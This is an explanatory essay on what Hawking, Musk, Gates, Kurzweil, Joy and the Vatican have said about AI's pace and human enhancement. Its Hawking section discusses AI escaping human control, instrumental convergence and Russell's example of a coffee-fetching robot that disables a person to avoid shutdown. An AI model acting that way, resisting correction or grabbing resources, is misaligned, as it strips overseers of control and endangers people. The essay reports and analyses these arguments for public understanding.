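# What Prominent Technologists and Public Figures Have Said About Slowing or Speeding Up AI and Changing Human Nature

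## The speakers, the two questions and the words they use

Since about 2000, well-known technologists, scientists and religious leaders have argued in public about artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds machines to do work that requires intelligence in people. The first question they debate is how fast AI should advance. The second is what human beings should be allowed to become, including whether people should use technology to raise their own abilities, merge with machines, or give way to them. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the Vatican have all taken positions that other people quote, adopt or attack.

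Kurzweil and the Vatican disagree on both questions. Kurzweil welcomes rapid progress in AI and expects people to merge with it. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, published *Antiqua et Nova* in 2025. It repeats Pope Francis's call for human responsibility and conscience to grow in proportion to the technology's power, and rejects any view of the body as an obstacle to overcome.

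People's views on how fast AI should advance do not determine their views on changing human nature, so the speakers cannot be divided simply into supporters and critics of technology. A person who thinks AI is advancing too fast to control may want brain implants developed as quickly as possible so that people can keep up. Someone else may want better AI at once, for medicine say, but want human bodies left as they are. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished AI from what he called intelligence amplification, which raises human ability through networks and closer links between people and computers. He thought amplification was a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, but potentially as wild as AI, so anyone who wants slow AI and fast enhancement still has to explain why enhancement is safer.

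### The five speakers

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes. He did no research in AI, so his warnings about it are an eminent scientist's judgement outside his own field. He had no AI business to protect, but he depended on a computer to write and speak because motor neurone disease had paralysed him.

Elon Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He helped found the AI company OpenAI in 2015 and the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, and he founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. He knows the industry as an owner and funder, and he has money at stake in both questions. He would gain from rules that hold back his competitors more than his own firms.

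Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft in 1975 and later turned to philanthropy, mostly in health, farming and education. He speaks as a software executive who has seen several major changes in computing. His fortune comes from Microsoft, which invested heavily in OpenAI, and his foundation hopes to use AI in poor countries, so a general slowdown would work against both his financial interests and his foundation's plans.

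Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, built early machines that read print aloud and recognised speech, so he has more hands-on experience of AI than the other speakers. He has worked at Google since 2012. He is known mainly for forecasts that give specific dates, and he hopes to live long enough to benefit from the life extension he predicts.

The Vatican, or Holy See, is the central government of the Catholic Church, which has about 1.4 billion members. It claims authority over faith and morals but has no special standing in computer science. It sells no AI, but it has a doctrine to defend, because people who came to think of the mind as software would no longer accept its teaching that a person is a unity of body and soul.

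A speaker can have any of these interests and still make a sound argument. The interests matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, such as a forecast or a report of what happens inside a company.

### Words for machines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Some definitions are stricter. The two dicasteries, for example, describe AGI as a single system that can perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. People using different definitions could disagree about whether the same system is AGI.

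Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which thinks as people do but much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever reach a human insight. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence was about the weakly superhuman kind.

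Three writers supplied much of this vocabulary before the public debate began. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could build still better ones. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a "postbiological" world in which intelligent machines take over from humanity as its descendants. Writing in 1993 for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when technology produces minds greater than human ones.

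Good called the process he described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of progress speeds up the next. The singularity is a supposed point after which technology changes too fast for unaided humans to follow. The two terms are often used together, but the singularity is the condition people would find themselves in after an intelligence explosion. Vinge traced the word "singularity" to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of accelerating progress approaching a singularity in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, which he called "a point where our models must be discarded". Kurzweil, who took up the term later, dates the singularity to 2045.

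### Words for changing people

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise human abilities beyond the healthy normal range, while healing brings a person back towards that range. Hawking's speech computer counts as healing because it made up for an ability he had lost to disease. An implant that let a healthy person remember every page of every book would be enhancement. Tools that stay outside the body are harder to classify. Vinge suggested that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. If a workstation counts as enhancement, then enhancement has been going on for decades and hardly anyone objects to that kind, so the dispute is over changes to the body and the brain.

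Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Posthumanism, as Vatican texts use the word, is the view that no fixed human form deserves to be preserved and that humans and machines may blend. Both definitions follow *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study by the International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians who advise the Vatican. The commission acknowledges that both definitions are still somewhat fluid. On its account, transhumanists keep human beings at the centre and want to perfect them, while posthumanists deny that humans have any special place. The commission is critical of both views. It calls the transhumanist hope of immortality naive and arrogant, and it treats posthumanism as a form of escapism.

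The Vatican's own usage shows this fluidity. A year earlier, the two dicasteries had described posthumanists as people who contend that technology will alter human identity until humanity may no longer count as truly human. This is a prediction, and a person could accept it with dismay. The commission describes posthumanists as believing that nothing worth keeping would be lost, which is a value judgment. Vinge used "Post-Human era" to mean only a time when humans are no longer the most intelligent beings.

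A post-biological future is one in which the leading minds run on machines rather than in living bodies. Some transhumanists hope for it, but transhumanism does not require it. Someone who wants to live two hundred healthy years in a human body, and does not want to live in a computer, is also a transhumanist.

### What "slow down" can refer to

People who call for AI to slow down, and people who object, often have different activities in mind. There are four main candidates.

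| Activity | What it covers | Who decides | What can continue if it slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The search for new methods and designs | Scientists, companies and those who fund them | Building and selling systems with known methods |
| Training | The long computing run that produces a model from data | For the largest models, a small number of companies | Research on small models, and sales of existing ones |
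| Release | Opening a finished model to customers, or publishing it for download | The developer | Training stronger models for use inside the company |
| Adoption | Putting AI to work in offices, schools, hospitals and armies | Employers, public bodies and households | Research, training and release |

Slowing down can mean several things. Relinquishment means choosing not to pursue a line of research because its results would be too dangerous. A pause halts the training of more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met. Pacing means deliberately holding progress to a rate that safeguards can match, without necessarily stopping it. Much of *Antiqua et Nova* concerns adoption. It asks people to judge individual applications in their particular contexts, and it assigns that task to everyone from users and families to international organisations.

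The distinction affects which objections apply. Vinge argued that laws or customs against automation only ensure that someone else gets the technology first, because the economic and military advantage is so great. This is a serious objection to one country's ban on research or training, since a rival country can continue. It is a much weaker objection to a school keeping chatbots out of its lessons, because the school gets the lessons it wanted whether or not neighbouring schools do the same.

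Many arguments for slowing any of the four rest on the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of full certainty about a serious harm is no reason to put off preventing it. Governments adopted a version of this rule for environmental damage at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992. That version leaves open how much action to take. Strong versions require innovators to show first that their technology is safe. Applied to AI, the weaker version would support testing and monitoring while experts still disagree about the danger. The strong version would bar a company from training a model until it had shown that the model would be safe, which may be impossible before the model exists.

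### How firmly a statement commits its author

The public record on these questions consists of interviews, open letters, essays, testimony and papal documents, and they don't all deserve equal weight. An interview remark commits a speaker least, because the interviewer picks the subject, the speaker answers on the spot, and an editor may print one sentence out of twenty. Such remarks are good evidence of what worried the speaker that day, but not of a considered policy.

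People sign open letters deliberately and cannot easily disown their signatures. But someone else usually wrote the letter, and people sign the same text for different reasons. A signature therefore shows that the signer agreed with the letter's demand, but not why they agreed or how long they will continue to agree.

A witness who knowingly lies to a court or a legislative inquiry may face prosecution, so testimony is the best source for facts such as what a founder knew or what a company did. The threat of prosecution does little to make forecasts more reliable, because an honest prediction that turns out wrong is not a crime. Witnesses in a lawsuit also want their side to win, which can bias their testimony.

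An essay tells readers the most about an argument because the author chooses the wording and has room to explain premises and conditions in more detail than most interviews allow. Vinge, for example, wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a prediction readers can check. He also described how he might be wrong. Some researchers suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than most of their colleagues believed. If they were right, he wrote, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and the singularity might never come.

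### The ranks of Vatican text

When a pope teaches, he means to commit his readers as well as himself. Catholics call the Church's teaching authority the magisterium. How fully they are expected to accept a text depends on who issued it and in what form.

An encyclical is a letter from the pope to the bishops, meant for all the faithful. The Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight* places encyclicals within the pope's ordinary teaching authority, below solemn definitions of dogma. Pius XII (1950) insisted in *Humani Generis* that they still call for consent, and that once a pope deliberately passes judgement on a disputed matter in an official document, theologians may no longer treat it as open. Pope Leo XIV chose this form to address AI. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo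 XIV* (2026), he signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital. It was published on 25 May.

*Antiqua et Nova* is a doctrinal note issued by a dicastery, one of the departments through which the pope governs. Pope Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. Under the instruction *Donum Veritatis* (Vatican, 1990), texts from the Vatican's doctrinal office share in the pope's ordinary teaching authority when he expressly approves them. The note's purpose is unusual. Such notes have often corrected errors or restated contested doctrine, but *AI and the Vatican*, a commentary on the text, describes its main purpose as helping believers and non-believers understand what AI is and how to use it well.

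A study by the International Theological Commission ranks lower because it is advice from theologians, even when the pope approves its publication. The commission normally has no more than thirty members, and John Paul II (1982), in *Tredecim Anni*, gave it the task of helping the magisterium by studying doctrinal problems. It may publish a text that a majority of its members has approved, provided the Holy See raises no difficulty. The commission approved *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* unanimously in 2025, and its president authorised publication in February 2026 after obtaining Leo XIV's approval.

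Popes also discuss AI in speeches and homilies. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal documents by authority and puts these well below encyclicals. It also cites the Second Vatican Council's teaching that a pope's frequent repetition of a doctrine helps show what he thinks, so a point he repeats in many speeches counts for more than a single remark.

Sentences within one document can also differ in authority. In *Donum Veritatis*, the Vatican asks for "religious submission of will and intellect" to teaching that is not definitive. It also admits that some Church documents may contain deficiencies when Church authorities apply solid principles to changing circumstances, though it denies that the authorities are habitually mistaken. *Antiqua et Nova* contains both doctrine and judgments about current circumstances. The two dicasteries restate doctrine when they root human dignity in the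 unity of body and soul. Their statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" describes the machines of January 2025, and a Catholic may check it against later machines.

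## Hawking's warning that machines could escape human control

Stephen Hawking warned about AI in a newspaper article, a broadcast interview, open letters, written answers to the public, a speech and a book. The article appeared in May 2014, and the book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, in October 2018, seven months after his death. His argument barely changed, and the book repeats whole sentences from the article. His most famous line comes from the interview, which commits a speaker less than the other forms do.

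### The statements in order

In May 2014 the Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an article Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine mind, was in cinemas, and the four warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. They pointed out that armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. They could imagine AI eventually outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing researchers and manipulating political leaders. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

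Hawking gave his famous warning in December 2014, when an interviewer asked about the new system he used to speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would take off on its own and redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. Gulf News' *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence ‘could spell end of human race’* gives a fuller version of his answer, in which he first called the primitive AI of the day very useful.

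The BBC also interviewed Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and thought nobody could know whether a machine smarter than people would help them, ignore them or destroy them. In his book, Hawking gives the same three possibilities as his own view, in almost the same words, and adds that he is an optimist who believes people can create AI for the good of the world. His considered position was therefore less certain than the interview suggests.

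In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter on research priorities. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, dates the letter to 11 January and counts more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. Thousands more signed later. The text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do" and does not mention superintelligence or extinction. People could support this research without sharing Hawking's fear. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, both signed, and both later criticised warnings like his.

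Hawking explained his reasoning most fully in October 2015, in written answers to Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) republished the answers on AI. A teacher had asked whether Hawking really believed in "evil AI". Hawking said the media often misrepresented him, and that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He thought the critical point would come when AI became better than people at designing AI. After that, he wrote, machine intelligence might end up exceeding ours by more than ours exceeds a snail's. He declined to say when this would happen, and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know.

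A year later he spoke at the opening of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. He warned that AI could develop "a will of its own" that conflicts with ours, according to the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. This fits poorly with his Reddit answers, in which a machine does damage by pursuing the goal it has. The book includes both versions, as extracts in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) show. The Reddit argument is better because it does not assume that a machine would rebel.

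### The argument and the anthill

Hawking never numbered his premises, but his statements supply four:

1. No law of physics prevents a machine from being more intelligent than a human brain.
2. A machine that is better than people at designing AI could improve itself repeatedly without their help.
3. People could not keep up, because biological evolution is slow.
4. A very capable machine whose goals differ from ours would harm us without malice.

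He concluded that the arrival of superintelligence would be either the best or the worst event in human history. The outcome depends on the fourth premise. If a superintelligence shared people's goals, the other three premises would be good news, because it would work tirelessly for those goals and keep getting better at achieving them. The second premise mainly affects how much time people have. Machines could also surpass people over many decades, which would give their makers longer to notice and correct mistakes.

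To illustrate the fourth premise, Hawking asked readers to imagine being in charge of a hydroelectric project whose reservoir will flood an anthill. The person in charge does not hate ants, but the project goes ahead and the ants drown. Hawking made it a green-energy project, so the harm comes from a goal that most people would support.

The ants die because the builders need their land, the ants cannot stop the dam, and the builders give no weight to their lives. The ants would survive if any of these facts were different, for example if they lived on higher ground or the law made the builders move the nests first. Similarly, a superintelligent AI would endanger people if it needed resources that they also need, had the power to take them, and pursued a goal that didn't include people's interests.

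Hawking took his reason for expecting a conflict over resources from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. A very intelligent machine would probably try to keep running and gain more resources whatever its final goal, because both make almost any goal easier to reach. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that the machine might understand the harm but would not treat it as a problem if its goal did not account for it.

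The comparison fails in one respect, because people design AI systems and can try to give them suitable goals, whereas the ants did not design the builders. The research Hawking called for depends on this difference.

### Machines smarter than brains

In the book, Hawking supported the first premise by arguing that there is no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes, and that evolution rules out any difference in kind between a worm's brain and a person's. People who believe that human thought depends on something non-physical will reject this, but the premise is otherwise hard to deny because it claims only that such a machine is possible.

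Some critics deny that "smarter than humans" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on one scale. Russell answered that by this reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, which probably have better short-term memories, yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

The more common objection is that the danger is far off. In February 2015 a journalist asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about the warnings from Hawking and Elon Musk. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Evil AI might become a serious problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he could not see how to work on it productively now. He thought human-level AI would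 need very different algorithms. Translation programs had processed far more text than any person could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people.

Russell replied that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the problem arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work. He also thought Mars was the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people there, while companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI. Hawking had made a similar point on Reddit. He wrote that working out how to make AI beneficial might take decades, so researchers should not leave it until the night before someone switches on the first strong AI.

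Ng's argument depended on the state of AI at the time. In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he explained that nearly all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, and that the supply of labelled data limited progress. Language models are now much less limited by this because they learn from ordinary text. Ng has not changed his mind about the danger. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he wrote that he deeply disagrees with people who fear human extinction, though he respects those who are sincere. That view is still possible, but the comparison with an empty planet no longer fits. Staff at the main Western AI companies wrote, in a statement that Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reprinted, that the leading firms believe they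 could be close to automating AI research.

### Self-improvement

Hawking took the second premise from I. J. Good, and for half a century nobody had much evidence for or against it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) compares the argument with the record of 2023 to 2025 and finds no case of sustained self-improvement. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport complains that AI companies avoid the technical difficulties by assuming that their models will solve them, which he calls a warmed-over version of an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Newport is entitled to ask which steps of the process anyone has seen, though the idea's age doesn't make it wrong.

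Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures in June 2026 on AI's role in its own coding. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company added to its main software in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Engineers were delivering eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, and one had not written a line in five months. Even so, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a system that designs and develops its own successor does not yet exist and is "not inevitable". Hawking had such a system in mind when he wrote of AI improving itself without human help.

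The amount of code is also a poor measure of research progress. Suppose writing code takes half the time of a research project, and AI makes that half eight times faster. The project then takes about 56 per cent as long, so the work goes less than twice as fast. The other half of the original time goes on choosing questions, waiting for experiments to run and deciding what the results mean. To speed research up much further, AI would have to take over those tasks too.

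An intelligence explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation of AI to the next. If one generation speeds up research by 10 per cent, the next by another 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 per cent. If every generation speeds it up by 10 per cent, the speed doubles about every seven generations. Anthropic's figures show that AI has sped up programming, but they cannot show which of these patterns AI research will follow.

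Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* make a similar point. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thinks the figures show a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accuses the big AI companies of joining a "hype train". Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, so it had a reason to make its technology sound powerful. But its central statistic concerns its own software, which it knows better than anyone, and it admits that it has not built the self-improving system that would impress investors most. The evidence of 2026 therefore supports part of Hawking's second premise. AI now does much of the work of building AI, but people still direct it, and nobody has shown that the process can run without them.

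### Could people keep up?

The slow pace of biological evolution, Hawking's reason for the third premise, supports it less than it seems to. People became far more capable between 1800 and 2000 with hardly any change in their genes, because they built better tools and institutions. Hawking said in 2016 that AI would amplify human minds, and he expected gene editing to produce what he called superhumans. The fair comparison is between a runaway AI and people who have powerful AI of their own.

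LeCun relies on this comparison. In a 2019 online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he argued that a machine built only to neutralise a dangerous superintelligence would win every time, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, took Russell's worry to be that a defending machine could also have the wrong goals, and would have weapons as well. If so, AI can help people keep up only if they can already trust it. Anthropic's engineers face an early version of this problem. They produce eight times as much code because AI now writes most of it, so they depend more on checking its work.

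### Harm without malice

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador disputed the fourth premise in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. As counterexamples, they cited orangutans, which are intelligent but live largely alone, and female elephants, which cooperate without clear hierarchies. They also argued that AI has no survival instinct unless someone builds one in, because it never went through natural selection.

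This objection is a good answer to the fear that AI would hate people or crave power, but Hawking had already rejected that fear when a biologist raised the same objection on Reddit. He agreed that a designed machine could have any goals, and replied with Omohundro's point that survival and resources help with nearly all of them.

Russell made the point more precise in the 2019 exchange. He imagined a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button to disable that person first. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 5 per cent, the robot's expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is better whenever there is any chance of being switched off, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

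LeCun answered that only unbelievably stupid engineers would build such a robot without safeguards. If they set a penalty of 10 for harming a person, pressing the button scores minus 9 and the robot leaves the person alone. Zador added that attacking people is risky because they fight back. If pressing the button carried a 20 per cent chance of losing the coffee, the expected reward would fall to 0.8, less than the robot would get by doing nothing.

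Both replies work in the coffee problem, where everyone knows what to protect, but Russell doubted that engineers could list in advance everything that people value. To show that companies correct bad objectives, LeCun had said that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had therefore given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people.

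But Facebook was able to change the objective, and LeCun expected people to correct future mistakes too, just as engineers learned from early jetliners that lost their wings. Hawking thought learning from mistakes would fail with strong AI. People made many mistakes with fire before they invented the fire extinguisher, he wrote in the book, but they may get only one chance with strong AI. The two sides disagree about whether a very capable machine would let people correct it after its first serious mistake. Bengio suspected that they also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when human survival was at stake.

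*Humanity in the Age of AI* reports that, by the end of 2025, nobody had observed lethal misalignment that could not be fixed. This is weak evidence against Hawking's warning, which concerns machines more capable than people. A superintelligence that nobody could correct would itself be the catastrophe, so the fact that none had appeared does not show that the danger is small. The finding does count against the claim that AI systems were already beyond control by then.

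### What Hawking asked for

Hawking did not ask for AI research to stop in any of these statements. Moss (2014) announced the 2014 article on a Cambridge website as a call for more research on AI's possible risks, and Hawking described it the same way in his 2016 speech. On Reddit, he said researchers should change their aim from "pure undirected artificial intelligence" to "beneficial intelligence". *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), the document that accompanied the January 2015 letter, lists examples of such work. The letter calls for contributions from economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. Hawking also hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty, which a halt to research would have delayed.

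Hawking did support one ban, on autonomous weapons. In July 2015 he joined Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than a thousand researchers in a letter against such weapons, according to the archived introduction to his Reddit answers (Hawking and r/Science AMAs, 2023, in *Science AMA Series*). A ban of this kind leaves other AI development unrestricted. In the book, he asked what a crash like the sudden stock-market collapse of 2010, which automated trading helped cause, would look like among armed machines.

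Hawking died five years before the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models, so nobody can say whether he would have signed it. He wanted researchers to learn how to control strong AI before anyone built it, and he thought this might take decades. He did not say what companies should do if they were about to build it before that research was finished. Supporters of a pause can argue that his premises would then require one, but he did not say so himself.

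## Joy and Kurzweil on whether to give up dangerous research

Hawking wanted AI research to continue, with more of it devoted to keeping AI under control. Fourteen years before Hawking's first warning, Bill Joy had argued that people should leave some research undone. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems and had led the design of an influential version of the Unix operating system. He tried out the argument in an October 1999 talk, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The full version, the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, appeared in *Wired* in April 2000.

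Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, traces much of Joy's alarm to Kurzweil's forecasts of how fast computers would improve, which Joy accepted while drawing gloomier conclusions. Kurzweil replied to Joy's essay in *Promise + Peril* (2000), writing that people often cast him as the optimist and Joy as the pessimist, but that he usually ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the dangers unrealistic. Both men expected the technologies to arrive and to be dangerous, but they disagreed about how much research to give up.

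### Joy's argument

Joy was worried about genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included AI. His argument has five steps:

1. These technologies can produce things that copy themselves.
2. People need knowledge to use them, but no rare materials or large factories.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to do harm on a scale that once took a government.
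4. Defences cannot stop every attack or accident.
5. People should therefore give up research whose results would be too dangerous.

Joy explained the first premise to Walker, in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, by comparing a bomb with influenza. A factory has to make each bomb and somebody has to set it off, whereas a flu virus copies itself, so the harm can grow far beyond the first act. Something that doubled daily would number more than a billion after thirty days. Some computer programs also copy themselves. Joy feared tiny self-copying machines too, which nobody has built, and thought the breakthrough that would make them possible was quite likely within twenty years.

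The second premise describes the main difference from nuclear weapons. Markoff (2000), who reported on the essay for the *New York Times*, quotes Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would enable people to use the new technologies. This is only partly true of AI, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can track and restrict in roughly the way they do uranium. But a trained model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can copy it.

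In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000), Joy listed seven ways in which the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear ones. They improve very fast, they copy themselves, and nobody can recall them after release. Businesses, rather than armies, develop them, and anyone with a powerful enough computer could use them. They also blur the line between machines and living things, and their effects are almost impossible to foresee.

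Joy was less clear about who would do the harm. He told Salon that he worried about "crazy people" designing diseases at home, not about companies, which society could probably manage. He told Walker that he worried more about a normal business venture with an unforeseen, disastrous result than about a James Bond villain. These two threats need different remedies. A government can inspect and fine companies, but to stop every malicious individual, it would have to restrict the information or the tools.

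Kurzweil disputes the fourth of these premises. Joy argued that attackers have an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defence "has to be perfect". If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one in a hundred attacks will get through.

Other critics doubted the whole forecast. Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people have always made apocalyptic predictions about technology, probably because change frightens them. Brown and Duguid compared Joy's essay with the 1950s, when some futurists promised a small nuclear power plant in every home and others expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither prediction came true. The comparison is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but Joy's argument needed only a serious chance of disaster, and the nuclear pessimists were reasonable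 to worry.

### The model of biological weapons

Joy wanted "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Markoff reports that Joy cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. President Nixon announced that decision in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do the same. In the essay, Joy explained the reasoning behind it. Inventing such weapons takes enormous effort but copying them is easy, so a country that develops them is likely to end up arming its enemies and is safer if it never starts.

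This reasoning answers Vinge's objection that a ban only ensures that someone else gets the technology first. If the main danger is that other people will copy the work, a country gains by stopping even when its rivals continue. In 1972, a treaty extended the American decision to other countries. For the new technologies, Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a strict code of ethics and report colleagues who broke it, because inspectors could not watch every laboratory.

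The precedent is badly flawed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for about two decades. The treaty had no inspectors to detect the programme, and the scientists involved did not expose it until it was many years old.

Biological weapons were also unusually easy to give up because they are worth little to anyone except an attacker. Genetics and AI have many other uses, and Joy told Salon that the new technologies would create great wealth. The treaty permits work on dangerous germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the relinquishment Joy admired banned one use of biology without restricting most of the knowledge.

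### Kurzweil's case for narrow limits

Kurzweil gave his fullest reply to a committee of the US House of Representatives, in his *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Joy's essay had partly inspired the hearing, although many experts thought its forecasts belonged in science fiction, according to the committee's briefing in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). Kurzweil repeated the argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

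Kurzweil argued that nobody can give up nanotechnology as a separate field. Engineers in hundreds of unconnected projects are making things smaller, each for its own reasons, and nanotechnology is the result. To stop it, a government would have to stop nearly all technology, which would take what he called a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario". He also argued that giving up biotechnology would mean telling people with cancer that researchers had cancelled their treatments because someone might misuse the same methods, and that a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have all the expertise.

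These objections do not fit together well. If nanotechnology needs hundreds of projects and an industrial economy, a few outlaws could hardly carry it on in secret. The argument that a ban would drive research underground works better for biology, where a small laboratory can do a lot. A government could enforce a ban on nanotechnology more easily than Kurzweil allows, but the ban would mean giving up many useful things.

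Kurzweil acknowledged that Joy had not asked for a ban on everything. He wrote that they disagreed only about the "granularity" of relinquishment, meaning how small a piece of research one can pick out and stop. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment and supported a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

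Kurzweil also liked a design called the broadcast architecture, in which a self-copying machine has to fetch the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer instead of carrying them itself. An operator can then stop the copying by shutting that computer down. Living things cannot work like this because every cell carries its own DNA, and Kurzweil admitted that biotechnology is more dangerous in this respect.

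AI is a difficulty for Kurzweil's approach. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he wrote that people can at least try to manage nanotechnology, "but superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". He hoped to avoid a conflict by having people merge with the machines. Merging is a much less definite safeguard than being able to switch a computer off, and it would not protect people if an uncontrollable superintelligence arrived before they could merge with it.

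### Computer viruses as a test case

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up was the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, people feared that more sophisticated ones would destroy the networks they infected. Programmers responded to each new virus, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers, though he gave no calculation. In his testimony, he added that defenders had succeeded because knowledge of viruses was widely available to responsible people, and that restricting it would have slowed them down.

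An obvious objection is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but Kurzweil thought this strengthened his case. He argued that because the viruses are mostly harmless, more people are willing to release them and society does less to stop them. A deadly threat would deter more of the people tempted to release it, and governments would respond far more intensely. He is probably right about the response, but governments usually respond after the first attack, and with a contagious disease the first attack may already be catastrophic.

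Software is also easier to repair. A company can send a correction to millions of machines within hours, and an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore its files from a copy. A vaccine has to go through trials, manufacturing and distribution before it can protect people, and it can't bring back those who have already died. Kurzweil's comparison of total damage with total benefit works for threats that cause many small losses, but it would have made nuclear weapons look harmless in any year without a nuclear war.

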